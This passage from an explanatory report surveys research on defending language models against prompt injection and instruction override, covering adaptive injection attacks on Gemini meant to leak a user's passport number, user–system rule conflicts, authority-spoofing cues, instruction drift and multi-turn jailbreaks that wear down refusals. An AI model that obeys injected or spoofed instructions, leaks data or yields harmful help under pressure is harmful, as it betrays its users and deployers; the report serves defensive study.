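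Geng and colleagues describe one case that may be fundamentally hard to defend against. When the attacker's goal resembles the user's task, an injection can just be false information. If a customer asks the shop's agent whether a supplier is still trading, an attacker can write that it has closed. The agent could follow its defensive prompt perfectly, treat the text as information rather than an instruction, and still repeat the lie.

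### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers who could practise against a defence with attackers who could not. In the test, a user asks Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise a calendar invitation. The invitation contains an injection meant to make the agent reveal the user's passport number, which appears earlier in the conversation.

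Three attack programs first developed injections against the undefended model, and the researchers tested these on the defended model. The programs then developed injections with the defence in place. The researchers scored each program's best injection on conversations that had not been used to develop it, so a single text had to work on many different users. The table gives the highest success rate among the three programs.

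| Defence | Developed without the defence | Developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | n/a |
| Explanation and examples, before the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning, after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Spotlighting here placed control tokens throughout the retrieved text, much like datamarking, so the weakness extends beyond delimiting. Practice helped attackers more than the highest success rates show. For the other two programs, attack success against Spotlighting rose from 18% to 82% and from 13% to 65%. The explanation with examples failed almost completely against an attacker who could practise, as Hines and colleagues had feared for worked examples.

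The warning after the text, which told the model not to expose the user's private information, did far better than the other prompts. Shi and colleagues attribute its success mainly to its position, since the explanation before the text did much worse. But the warning also forbade exactly what the attacker wanted, while the explanation described injections in general. Sandwiching also adds text at the end, and adaptive search still beat it on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% of cases. That test used a different model and a different attacker, but it suggests that position alone does not explain the warning's success.

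Shi and colleagues think the warning probably overfits their simple setting, in which the attacker needed one extra action. A warning about private data might not stop an attack that makes a payment or deletes a file. It would also hinder a user who wants the agent to send a passport number to an airline.

The rate may also be low because the attack programs were limited. In 8 of the 24 combinations of attacker and defence, practising against the defence produced a weaker attack than practising without it. The researchers suspect that some defended models gave the programs poor feedback while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. A stronger search program or a group of people might therefore get past the warning more often.

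The Gemini team also used the warning to train Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, running a model with the warning in place to generate examples of safe replies. Injections developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. This drop overstated the new model's safety, because the strongest attack program still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test when it developed injections against Gemini 2.5 itself.

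Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced this to 6.2%. In this scenario, the prompt contributed far more than the training. The training did more in an email scenario, where it cut the same program's success rate from 99.8% to 53.6%. If an attacker sent one invitation to each of 1,000 users like those in the test, a 6.2% success rate would still expose about 62 passport numbers.

### Repeated attempts and the attacker's cost

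An attacker can also keep trying against one target. If a defensive prompt lets through 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The attacker reaches an even chance after 69 attempts.

Attempts are only approximately independent. A model that ignores an email will probably ignore an identical one, so repeating the same text raises the chance of success less than the formula implies. Some tasks are also harder to attack than others. If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per task would succeed at least once on about 43% of tasks instead of 63%. Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than the formula implies because they learn from each failure.

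Supporters of defensive prompts can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and say they are not studying how hard each defence is to break. A prompt that made attacks take ten times as much effort would deter some attackers, but the final success rates might not reflect this.

Their data include the median number of attempts before the first success, which gives a partial answer. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed 13 attempts with no prompt and 14 with either Spotlighting or sandwiching. On Llama 3.3, it needed 14 with no prompt or with Spotlighting, and 17 with sandwiching.

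Spotlighting cut the fixed attack's success rate on Meta SecAlign from 5% to 1%. At those rates, an attacker making independent attempts would need 14 attempts for an even chance of success without Spotlighting and 69 with it. But the search program needed a median of 37 attempts with or without Spotlighting, so the defense did not make the model any harder for it to break.

Spotlighting may have made attacks harder on GPT-5 Mini, where the median number of attempts needed to succeed rose from 58 to 73.5. The medians exclude searches that never succeeded, which made up more than half of those with Spotlighting, so the true increase was probably larger. With sandwiching, the median fell to 38.

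The attacks also required few resources. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 developing a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. *PIArena* used an open model with only 4 billion parameters as the attacker.

A better objection is that the search program received the agent's response to every attempt, while a stranger who emails the shop's agent may see no response. An attacker can practise on a public product by opening an account, but usually can't practise on a company's private agent. Shi and colleagues' first round is closer to an attack on a private agent. In that round, two of the three programs succeeded less than 20% of the time against Spotlighting, but the third still succeeded 75% of the time.

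## Tests in which the user contradicts the system prompt

Instruction override can happen without an attacker. Suppose the shop tells its agent to answer only in English, and a customer asks for a reply in French. Both the request and a French reply are harmless, but an agent that answers in French has followed the lower-ranked instruction. Researchers use conflicts like this to measure how reliably models follow the system prompt when safety training doesn't also push them to refuse the user's request.

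### Harmless conflicts in *Control Illusion*

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built a test from six pairs of opposite instructions:

- English only, or French only
- all capitals, or all lower case
- at least 300 words, or fewer than 50
- at least ten sentences, or fewer than five
- include certain keywords, or leave them out
- use a given word at least five times, or less than twice

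The researchers combined each pair of opposing instructions with 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They put one instruction in the system message and its opposite in the user message with the task, then swapped the two. This gave 1,200 conflicts, and they wrote a longer, more natural version of each. A program can check which instruction a reply satisfied.

Because of the swap, a model that ignored roles and always wrote in lower case would still satisfy the system's instruction in half of the conflicts about capitals. A score far below 50% means the model favoured the user or satisfied neither instruction.

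The first three columns of figures in the table come from the short prompts. The last column is an average over six conflict set-ups, including the longer prompts and some that repeated the task in the system message.

| Model | One instruction, no conflict | System's instruction kept in conflict | Same, with emphasis | Average in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
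| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

With no conflict, the models followed an instruction between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time across the short and long prompts, so they were able to do what the system message asked. When the user contradicted the system message, every model followed it less than half the time on average. Adding "emphasis", a sentence in the system message telling the model that it must always follow the rule, raised GPT-4o's compliance by 17 points with the short prompts but by only 5 with the long ones.

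The scoring is strict: a reply in English with a French translation satisfies neither instruction, although a user might be happy with it. All six models also preferred lower case, more than ten sentences and leaving the keywords out, regardless of which instruction ranked higher. A system prompt will therefore seem to have more authority than it has if it asks for what the model would do anyway.

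Geng and colleagues also tried numbering the two instructions and stating which one took priority. This helped, and the statement worked about as well in the user message as in the system message. For these models, the wording apparently mattered more than the message role in setting the priority.

All six models date from 2024, so their scores are history and say little about current products.

### Rules from deployed assistants

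*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses more realistic rules than a requirement to reply in capitals, which few developers need. Its benchmark, RealGuardrails, has 14 system prompts adapted from assistants that people had published on OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat, a similar service from Hugging Face.

The researchers wrote 239 test cases by hand. The user's message follows the system prompt's rules in some cases and conflicts with them in others, but none uses jailbreak techniques. One system prompt restricts the assistant to writing sales emails. The user, who probably doesn't know about this rule, can't work out how to cancel an Apple subscription and asks for an email to the company's chief executive. GPT-4o explained that it could only help with sales emails, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the message.

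Another 504 cases fill the conversation with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to see whether the model drifts from its assigned job. GPT-4o judged the replies against each prompt's rules, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 94% of a sample of 134.

Mu and colleagues found that reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek improved on earlier models, but unevenly, and that no technique they tried made system prompts reliable. These results also predate the current generation of models.

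In their most striking test, which involved no conflict, the researchers added between one and 20 simple rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain words under certain conditions. As the number of rules grew, the pass rates of all five models tested fell towards zero. If a pass requires following every rule, much of that fall would occur even if the models followed each individual rule as reliably as before. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, will follow all 20 only 12% of the time. The real prompts in the researchers' collection contained about five rules each.

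When a user contradicts a system rule and the model breaks the rule, the model may have given the user's instruction priority, or it may have failed to apply the rule for another reason. Conflict tests need matching cases without a conflict to tell these failures apart.

### Newer models on IH-Benchmark

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a paper by researchers at the security company HiddenLayer, includes such cases in a much larger test. The researchers tested 32 model configurations, counting different reasoning settings of one model separately, and ran every scenario five times. In 499 scenarios, the user's request conflicts with a system prompt rule about format, permitted topics, accurate reporting, disclosure of data or use of tools. In another 1,824, the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool's output.

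When the user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed its rule 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% in the matching cases without a conflict. GPT 5.4 followed it 98.3% of the time. Qwen 3 235B, which did worst on the benchmark as a whole, followed it 60.4% of the time.

These scores are far above those in *Control Illusion*, but the difference overstates the progress. McCauley and colleagues counted a refusal as keeping a prohibition, while *Control Illusion* required a reply that satisfied the system's instruction. Many of the rules in the newer test restrict topics, and models follow those 93.8% of the time. Some of its system prompts also warn the model about attempts to override them. The closest comparison is probably with the rules on format and wording, where the newer models averaged 84.5% and GPT 5.4 scored 97.9%. The best recent models have almost certainly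 improved a lot, but these two tests can't establish by how much. Even the newest models tested are behind the leading models of late 2026.

The benchmark also measures how much the wording of a system prompt can help, by comparing three versions of each rule on a set of 99 conflicts. The first version stated the rule plainly. The second closed some loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. The third also gave the model a scripted refusal.

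| Model | Plain rule | With override warning | With scripted refusal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The warning, only a few sentences long, removed about two-thirds of the failures, mostly among the models that did worst without it. The version with a scripted refusal tests both whether a model keeps the original rule and whether it declines in the scripted words. A model that kept the rule but declined in its own words failed, so the lower average doesn't mean that more models broke the rule.

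These are fixed requests, however, so the gain may not hold against people who revise their attempts.

Some failures occurred because the model failed to detect the conflict. One system prompt forbids the word "example". A user can contradict it directly, by asking the model to say the word, or indirectly, by asking what "e.g." means, which is hard to answer without using the word. Average scores were slightly lower for indirect requests (83.1%) than for direct ones (85.8%), but the gap was larger for Grok 4.20 with reasoning, which scored 86.3% on indirect requests and 96.3% on direct ones.

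The kind of rule mattered more. Models obeyed a ban on one named tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time.

Models did worse when the conflicting instruction came from a tool, keeping to the higher-ranked instruction 69.6% of the time. A detailed warning in the system prompt about trusting tool outputs raised the average from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same rate and reached only 35.2%. xAI listed no safety prompt for that Grok model when it reported a poor score on AgentDojo. A warning could apparently have made up much of the shortfall, at least against fixed injections.

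### Separating position, role and label

Another benchmark, *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 models on aligned and conflicting instructions from system messages, users, earlier conversation and tools. It also found that models often followed lower-ranked instructions over higher-ranked ones. But *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell why from tests of this kind. A system prompt comes first in the input, has a special role marker and usually reads like a policy, and any of these features could be responsible when a model ignores it.

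Laddha and colleagues kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied how it reached the model. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool and a saved note each specify a different style for field names in a piece of code. A program checks which style the model used. The researchers tested 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families. They ran the Qwen models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million scored replies.

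The order of two conflicting instructions had a strong effect, but its direction depended on whether they were in the same message. Models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, which puts the system prompt in the weaker position because it is a separate message that comes first. Order also matters to developers whose system prompts contradict themselves, since models followed the second of two conflicting lines there at most 36% of the time.

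Putting the operator's policy in the system message often gave it no advantage. The researchers placed the policy first in the conversation, either in the real system message (the developer message on gpt-oss) or in a user message that labeled it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy prevailed over the user's contradictory instruction less often when it was in the system message than when it was in the labeled user message. This was true in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Perhaps these models treat a system message as background and a user message as work to carry out, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

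The three families still behaved very differently. All 24 Qwen configurations followed the operator's instruction less than half the time when a later instruction conflicted with it. The rate was 6% for Qwen 3 14B and 42% for Qwen 3.5 27B, both without reasoning. gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction in most conflicts, at least when it took any action.

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Mu and colleagues describe the ranking as "not directly programmed but learned", so a model trained on many examples of it should follow it more often than one trained on few. Geng and colleagues offer the same explanation for GPT-4o's relatively good scores. Neither comparison proves this explanation, because the models differ in many other ways. Experiments that train a model on the hierarchy and compare it with the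 same model without that training provide better evidence.

Another test replaced roles with an explicit ranking in the text. Each instruction had a number, and the models were told to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted. Reasoning helped Qwen models apply this rule. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, followed it 66% of the time without reasoning and 88% with it. But no model followed even a two-level ranking at least 95% of the time.

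Laddha and colleagues tested no closed models and none larger than 122 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading commercial systems. But their results are consistent with those from IH-Benchmark, where Qwen 3 235B followed a plainly worded system rule only a third of the time.

### Social cues in the text

In the March 2026 version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues report that cues of authority, expertise and consensus influenced models more than system and user roles did. They suggest that models absorb social hierarchies from pretraining text, and that the later training on roles is weaker.

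In the social-cue tests of *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), one instruction came from a chief executive and its opposite from an intern, or one came from the journal *Nature* and the other from a personal blog, or a majority supported one and a minority supported the other. Both instructions were always in the user message, so the test never set a user who claims to be a chief executive against a real system prompt, which is the conflict that would worry a developer. It compared how well a social cue separates two instructions within one message with how well roles separate them across two. Laddha and colleagues later found that putting both instructions in the same message can itself change which one the model follows.

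Other work suggests that a bare credential may influence a model less than a direct claim to be in charge. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) paired models with a partner and measured which one gave way. Describing the partner's qualifications and experience made a difference of only 6%, which could easily be chance, while stating outright whose judgement took precedence made a difference of 35%. The study tested deference between partners rather than responses to conflicting instructions, so this evidence is indirect.

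A label can also affect what a model accepts as fact. Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note supported a wrong answer to a trivia question and claimed, without any other evidence, to come from a verified source. In seven of the eight models tested, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. If models judge authority partly from wording, as Ye and colleagues' probes also suggest, anyone who can write to the model can imitate authority.

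### Recognising a conflict without resolving it

A model that breaks a system rule may have missed the contradiction, or it may have noticed it and chosen the wrong instruction. Readers can seldom tell which from the reply, because models rarely mention the conflict. In Laddha and colleagues' tests of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

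The older models in *Control Illusion* mentioned the conflict somewhat more often, in up to 20% of replies. When GPT-4o mentioned a conflict, it followed the system prompt's instruction 48% of the time, the user's less than 1% of the time, and neither 51% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, followed the user in half of such replies.

Zeng used about 120,000 conflicting prompts to look for signs that the smaller Llama model detects conflicts internally. Probes on the model's activations could predict, before it produced any text, whether the reply would follow the higher-ranked instruction, the lower-ranked one or neither. They scored above 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information was available from fairly early in the model's processing. Conflicts between system and user instructions formed a different pattern from conflicts between social cues.

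Zeng then estimated how much each instruction contributed to the first token of the reply. In 26% of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, which Zeng treats as a sign that the model had detected the conflict. The system's instruction prevailed in only 11% of those cases. When only one instruction was presented as having majority support, the two pushed in opposite directions less often (16%), but the instruction with the claimed support prevailed 72% of the time.

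On this reading, the model detects the conflict but does not reliably resolve it in favour of the system prompt. The evidence is weak, though. It comes from one small model, and two pieces of text can push a prediction in opposite directions without the model representing them as contradictory. The first token also reveals little about whether a reply will be five sentences long or ten.

Zeng also tried to correct the problem by shifting the model's activations in system–user conflicts towards the pattern seen with majority support. In the few cases examined, this changed how the model followed instructions but didn't make it favour the system's. The model's deference to a majority apparently can't simply be transferred to the system prompt.

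### From harmless conflicts to harmful requests

A model that answers in French against the shop's instructions may still refuse to help with a weapon, because its safety training covers weapons but not the choice of language. McCauley and colleagues tested mostly harmless behaviour so that their scores would reflect how models rank instructions rather than their general safety training.

Their results contain some evidence that the two are separate. When an instruction arrived in a tool's output, models resisted it 80% of the time if it would have disclosed information and 78% if it called for an unauthorised action, but only 50% if it changed the format of the answer. The gap was wider for GLM 5, at 91% for disclosure and 38% for format. McCauley and colleagues can't rule out that developers trained their models specifically against leaks and unwanted actions. But the pattern disappeared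 when the user made the request, with models keeping rules about disclosure 82% of the time and rules about format 84.5% of the time.

A model that scores well on harmless conflicts may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks because many jailbreaks, as Wallace and colleagues noted, don't contradict anything in the system prompt.

Some overrides may not be mistakes. A developer who asks for concise emails may be happy for the model to write a long one for a user who needs it. Geng and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by writing rules such as "no other language is allowed", but a developer could reasonably intend a plain preference about length or naming style as a default that users may change. Counting every such override as a failure makes models look less obedient than their developers would consider them.

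The shop's rule about customer records is much less ambiguous. IH-Benchmark tests a nearly identical case, in which the model's context contains customer data and a user asks for it. On the disclosure rules that include this case, GPT 5.4 succeeded 95.5% of the time and Grok 4.20 with reasoning 68.5%. Each user in that test sent only one message, but a real customer could keep asking after a refusal.

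## What happens to system instructions in long conversations

When the shop's agent refuses a request, the customer can send another message. The shop's rule is still in the model's input, but it makes up a smaller share of the text after each exchange. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models follow a system prompt less closely as a conversation goes on. They call this failure instruction drift.

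### Drift without an attacker

The researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French or to sound joyful. To measure drift, they went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a test question, and used a short program to score how well the answer followed that copy's instruction. Their 100 system prompts covered languages, answer formats, characters, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember.

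In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also began to follow the other chatbot's system prompt, although it had seen only that chatbot's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its own prompt more consistently, but its score for doing so still dropped by 10%. Both models date from 2023.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used more realistic prompts in *SysBench*. They adapted 500 system messages from real logs, wrote five user messages for each, and tested 16 models. A typical user message involved two or three of the system message's rules, and about a fifth of the user messages contradicted the system message. GPT-4o checked the replies against manually written checklists and agreed with human judges more than 94% of the time.

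In conversations whose messages build on each other, GPT-4o followed every applicable rule in its first reply 84.8% of the time, but in all five replies only 33.7% of the time. The gap between these figures overstates the drift, because a single error in any reply counts against the second figure. Even without drift, five independent replies that are each right 84.8% of the time would all be right only 44% of the time.

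Dividing each published figure by the one before it gives a better measure of drift, which is how often a reply followed the rules when all earlier replies had done so:

| Model and type of conversation | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, related messages | 85% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, independent messages | 78% | 78% | 77% | 72% | 79% |
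| Qwen 2.5 72B, related messages | 79% | 74% | 72% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, independent messages | 69% | 75% | 69% | 65% | 64% |

On this measure, GPT-4o hardly drifted over five replies, while Qwen became clearly less reliable when the messages were related. The true drift may be larger for both models, because conversations without an early error probably have easier rules. But Qin and colleagues suggest that conversations with related messages tend to open with a simple one, which would make later replies look worse by comparison.

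### When the user contradicts the system prompt more than once

*IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which the user openly disagrees with the system prompt. It used IHEval, whose system messages set rules such as writing in capitals or in two paragraphs. The main example was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was trained to respect the instruction hierarchy and received an extra signal on each token marking its role.

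In conversations with a single user message that contradicted the system prompt, this model followed the system's rules 26.8% of the time. In longer conversations with a contradiction, the rate was 12.6%. The model did worst when the user contradicted the system prompt in both an earlier message and the latest one.

Not all the other models declined in longer conversations as the trained Llama did. Qwen3 4B fell from 31.3% to 23.1%, and Qwen3 8B only from 27.7% to 25.8%. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.1% to 31.2%. This may be because in some of the longer conversations, only the user's earlier message contradicts the system prompt, and the latest request doesn't.

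### Refusals under sustained pressure

The tests above measure whether models follow their system prompts, mostly on harmless matters. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how well models keep refusing harmful requests when a user persists. It describes no defensive system prompt for the tested models and doesn't compare conversations with and without one. Its results therefore show a general loss of safety, which could occur whether or not the models were also following their system prompts less closely.

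The researchers tested three open models on two requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for help with building a weapon. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. In the short conversations, the model wrote two replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two responses to each reply, and the branching continued to a depth of 11 messages after the opening request, counting both sides. Each tree then had 2,048 branches, each with six model replies. The researchers built ten trees for each model and request, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

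In one of Llama 3.2 3B's trees, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% at depth 11. The researchers then ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, each to a depth of 101, with 51 replies from the model. The table shows the share of safe replies, with the short conversations averaged over ten trees.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
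|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The exact percentages are less certain than one would expect from the number of replies. Ten trees contain only 20 first replies, and each of these leads to half of the final replies in its tree. No human checked the classifier's labels, and Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a hostile conversation might affect how a classifier scores later replies. But safety fell substantially in all six cases, so the decline is probably real for these models.

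The models are fairly small, and larger commercial ones may hold up better. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-message conversations in Japanese that led towards breaches of medical ethics. The median safety score fell from 9.5 out of 10 for the first reply to 5.5 for the third. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. However, these conversations were fixed in advance, so the user couldn't adapt to a refusal as the simulated user in the other study could.

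### Three possible explanations

One explanation for drift is that the system prompt loses influence as it gets further away. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues added up the weights on the system prompt:

π(t) = Σ αₜ,ᵢ, summed over the tokens i of the system prompt

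Here αₜ,ᵢ is the weight on token i when the input is t tokens long. In one head of Llama 2 7B, this share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one round to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen smoothly with every new token, whoever wrote it. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation based on a simplified model, in which the language model's own text stays close to the system prompt in its internal representations and the user's text can move away from it.

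Qin and colleagues found that open models gave less attention to the system message as conversations went on, and that this attention broadly tracked how well the models followed the message. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and adherence fall together. Liu, Jang and colleagues found evidence that distance from the system prompt isn't the only reason models fail to follow it. They measured each role's influence by removing its text and calculating how much the probabilities for the first token of the reply changed. Even when they moved the system prompt to the end of the input, right before the reply, the user's text had more influence than the system prompt in the cases where Llama broke the system's rules.

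A second explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. If the shop's agent has answered one question about a neighbour's order, the conversation contains an example of the agent breaking the rule, and the model may continue the pattern.

The evidence for this is better because researchers have changed the earlier replies and observed the effect. When Liu, Jang and colleagues replaced those replies with a neutral sentence, models followed the system prompt more often. Adherence rose further when the researchers instead used replies that GPT-4o had written to a version of the user's message without the contradiction. Qin and colleagues found that replacing a model's earlier replies with correct ones improved its later replies. The improvement was larger when messages built on each other and no bigger than random variation when they were independent.

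A third explanation applies mainly to attacks. A user can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless, so a model that judges them one at a time has little reason to refuse. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some categories of request that seemed benign in a single message could be much more effective as attacks over several. They built their collection from attacks that had worked, so it shows that such attacks exist but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

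The fall in scores on *JMedEthicBench* is limited evidence for this explanation, because the benchmark's conversations start with a benign question and become more harmful. A model that processed each message separately would also score lower towards the end.

### More attempts or a changed conversation?

Multi-turn attacks may also do well because they give the attacker more chances. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), these attacks usually combine several advantages, including the freedom to retry and change direction, and a higher success rate may come only from a larger search budget. Chouldechova and colleagues found that repetition alone can achieve a lot, even with plain harmful requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar control that tried each of 50 requests 100 times on Llama 2 7B Chat without using a jailbreak.

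Extra attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but they don't by themselves make later attempts more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Salmani and Lewis report safety separately for each position in the conversation, so extra attempts can't explain their results. None of Llama's 20 first replies to the medical request was unsafe, compared with 57% of its sixth replies.

However, the simulated user could read the replies and may have become better at eliciting unsafe ones. Salmani and Lewis found some evidence against this in the longer conversations, where the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe over time while the model's replies became less safe. But they caution that a user can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly through messages labelled safe.

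A direct test would give the same attacker the same number of messages in two conditions. In one, the model would see the whole conversation. In the other, the model would receive each message in a new conversation, but the attacker would still see every reply and revise the next message. Similar success rates would suggest that the attacker benefits mainly from extra attempts and feedback, while a higher rate in the continuous conversation would show that its history matters. A third condition would replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text to show how much of that effect comes from the model staying consistent with those replies.

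The answer would affect what a deployer should do. Starting a new conversation after a refusal removes the accumulated history but lets the attacker try again. Limiting attempts per account reduces retries but does little about a conversation that has already gone wrong.

### Repeating the system prompt

If a system prompt loses influence during a conversation, one possible remedy is to repeat it. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting hidden copies of the prompt before some or all of the user's messages. Repetition reduced drift in Llama 2 70B Chat, especially in later rounds.

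They compared repetition with their own method, split-softmax, which directly increases the model's attention to the original system prompt. It changes the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later. It adds no text, but the developer needs access to the model's internal calculations.

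Both methods lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and stronger versions lowered it more. Repetition also takes up space in the context window, which limits how much text a model can process at once. Repeating a 500-token system prompt before each of 50 messages would add 25,000 tokens.

The experiment used only five system prompts with harmless instructions, and nobody was trying to defeat them. Repeating the system prompt would probably help less against an attacker, because a copy placed before the user's message still leaves that message last, and earlier replies that broke the rule remain in the conversation. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task rather than the developer's rules, also failed against most adaptive attacks on agents.

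Stating the hierarchy more forcefully at the start had mixed results. Liu, Jang and colleagues added a notice to the system prompt saying that the system prompt's instructions had absolute priority over the user's and telling the model to disregard any conflicting request throughout its response. The table shows how often models followed the system's rules when the user contradicted them.

| Model | One message, no notice | One message, with notice | Longer conversation, no notice | Longer conversation, with notice |
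|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 15.7% | 31.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.3% | 39.7% | 23.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 48.9% | 25.8% | 27.5% |

For Qwen3 8B, the notice added 21 points with a single message but less than 2 points in longer conversations. A developer who tested it only on single messages would badly overestimate its value. On Llama, it also reduced adherence from 65.9% to 53.9% in longer conversations without any contradiction, so it seems to have interfered with following the rules in general.

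The paper's method, IHDec, raised Llama's score in longer conversations that contained a contradiction from 31.2% to 50.7% without changing the prompt. It detects when lower-ranked text has more influence than higher-ranked text and adjusts next-token probabilities to compensate. It roughly doubles the time a model takes to generate each token and works only on models whose internal calculations the developer can access.

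The self-reminder experiment on ChatGPT comes closest to testing a defensive prompt against a multi-turn attack. The reminder protected email addresses much less when earlier messages had led up to the request, even though the reminder was right next to the request. None of the studies of longer conversations described here compares a persistent attacker's success with and without a defensive prompt, so they don't show how quickly such a prompt loses its effect under attack or whether repeating it would help.

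## Training models to obey the system prompt

A deployer can repeat the system prompt or state its priority more forcefully, but the model may still give the user's text more weight. A company that trains its own models can try to change that weighting through training. OpenAI has published two such experiments, in 2024 and 2026. In both, the researchers also tested a system prompt that explained the instruction hierarchy, so the results give some evidence of what training adds beyond such a prompt.

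### The 2024 experiment

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, on two kinds of examples. In one kind, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one. To create these examples, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. These examples taught it to keep following ordinary user instructions.

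In the other kind, the lower-ranked instruction conflicted with the higher-ranked one. The researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed.

They used a defensive prompt to make some of these examples. For narrow tasks such as summarising a text, they added a system message telling a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. GPT-4 checked the replies, and the researchers discarded those in which the injection had worked. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the remaining replies without the defensive prompt, so that it learned to respond as if it had been given the prompt and followed it. Google DeepMind later used its warning about private data in a similar way to train Gemini 2.5.

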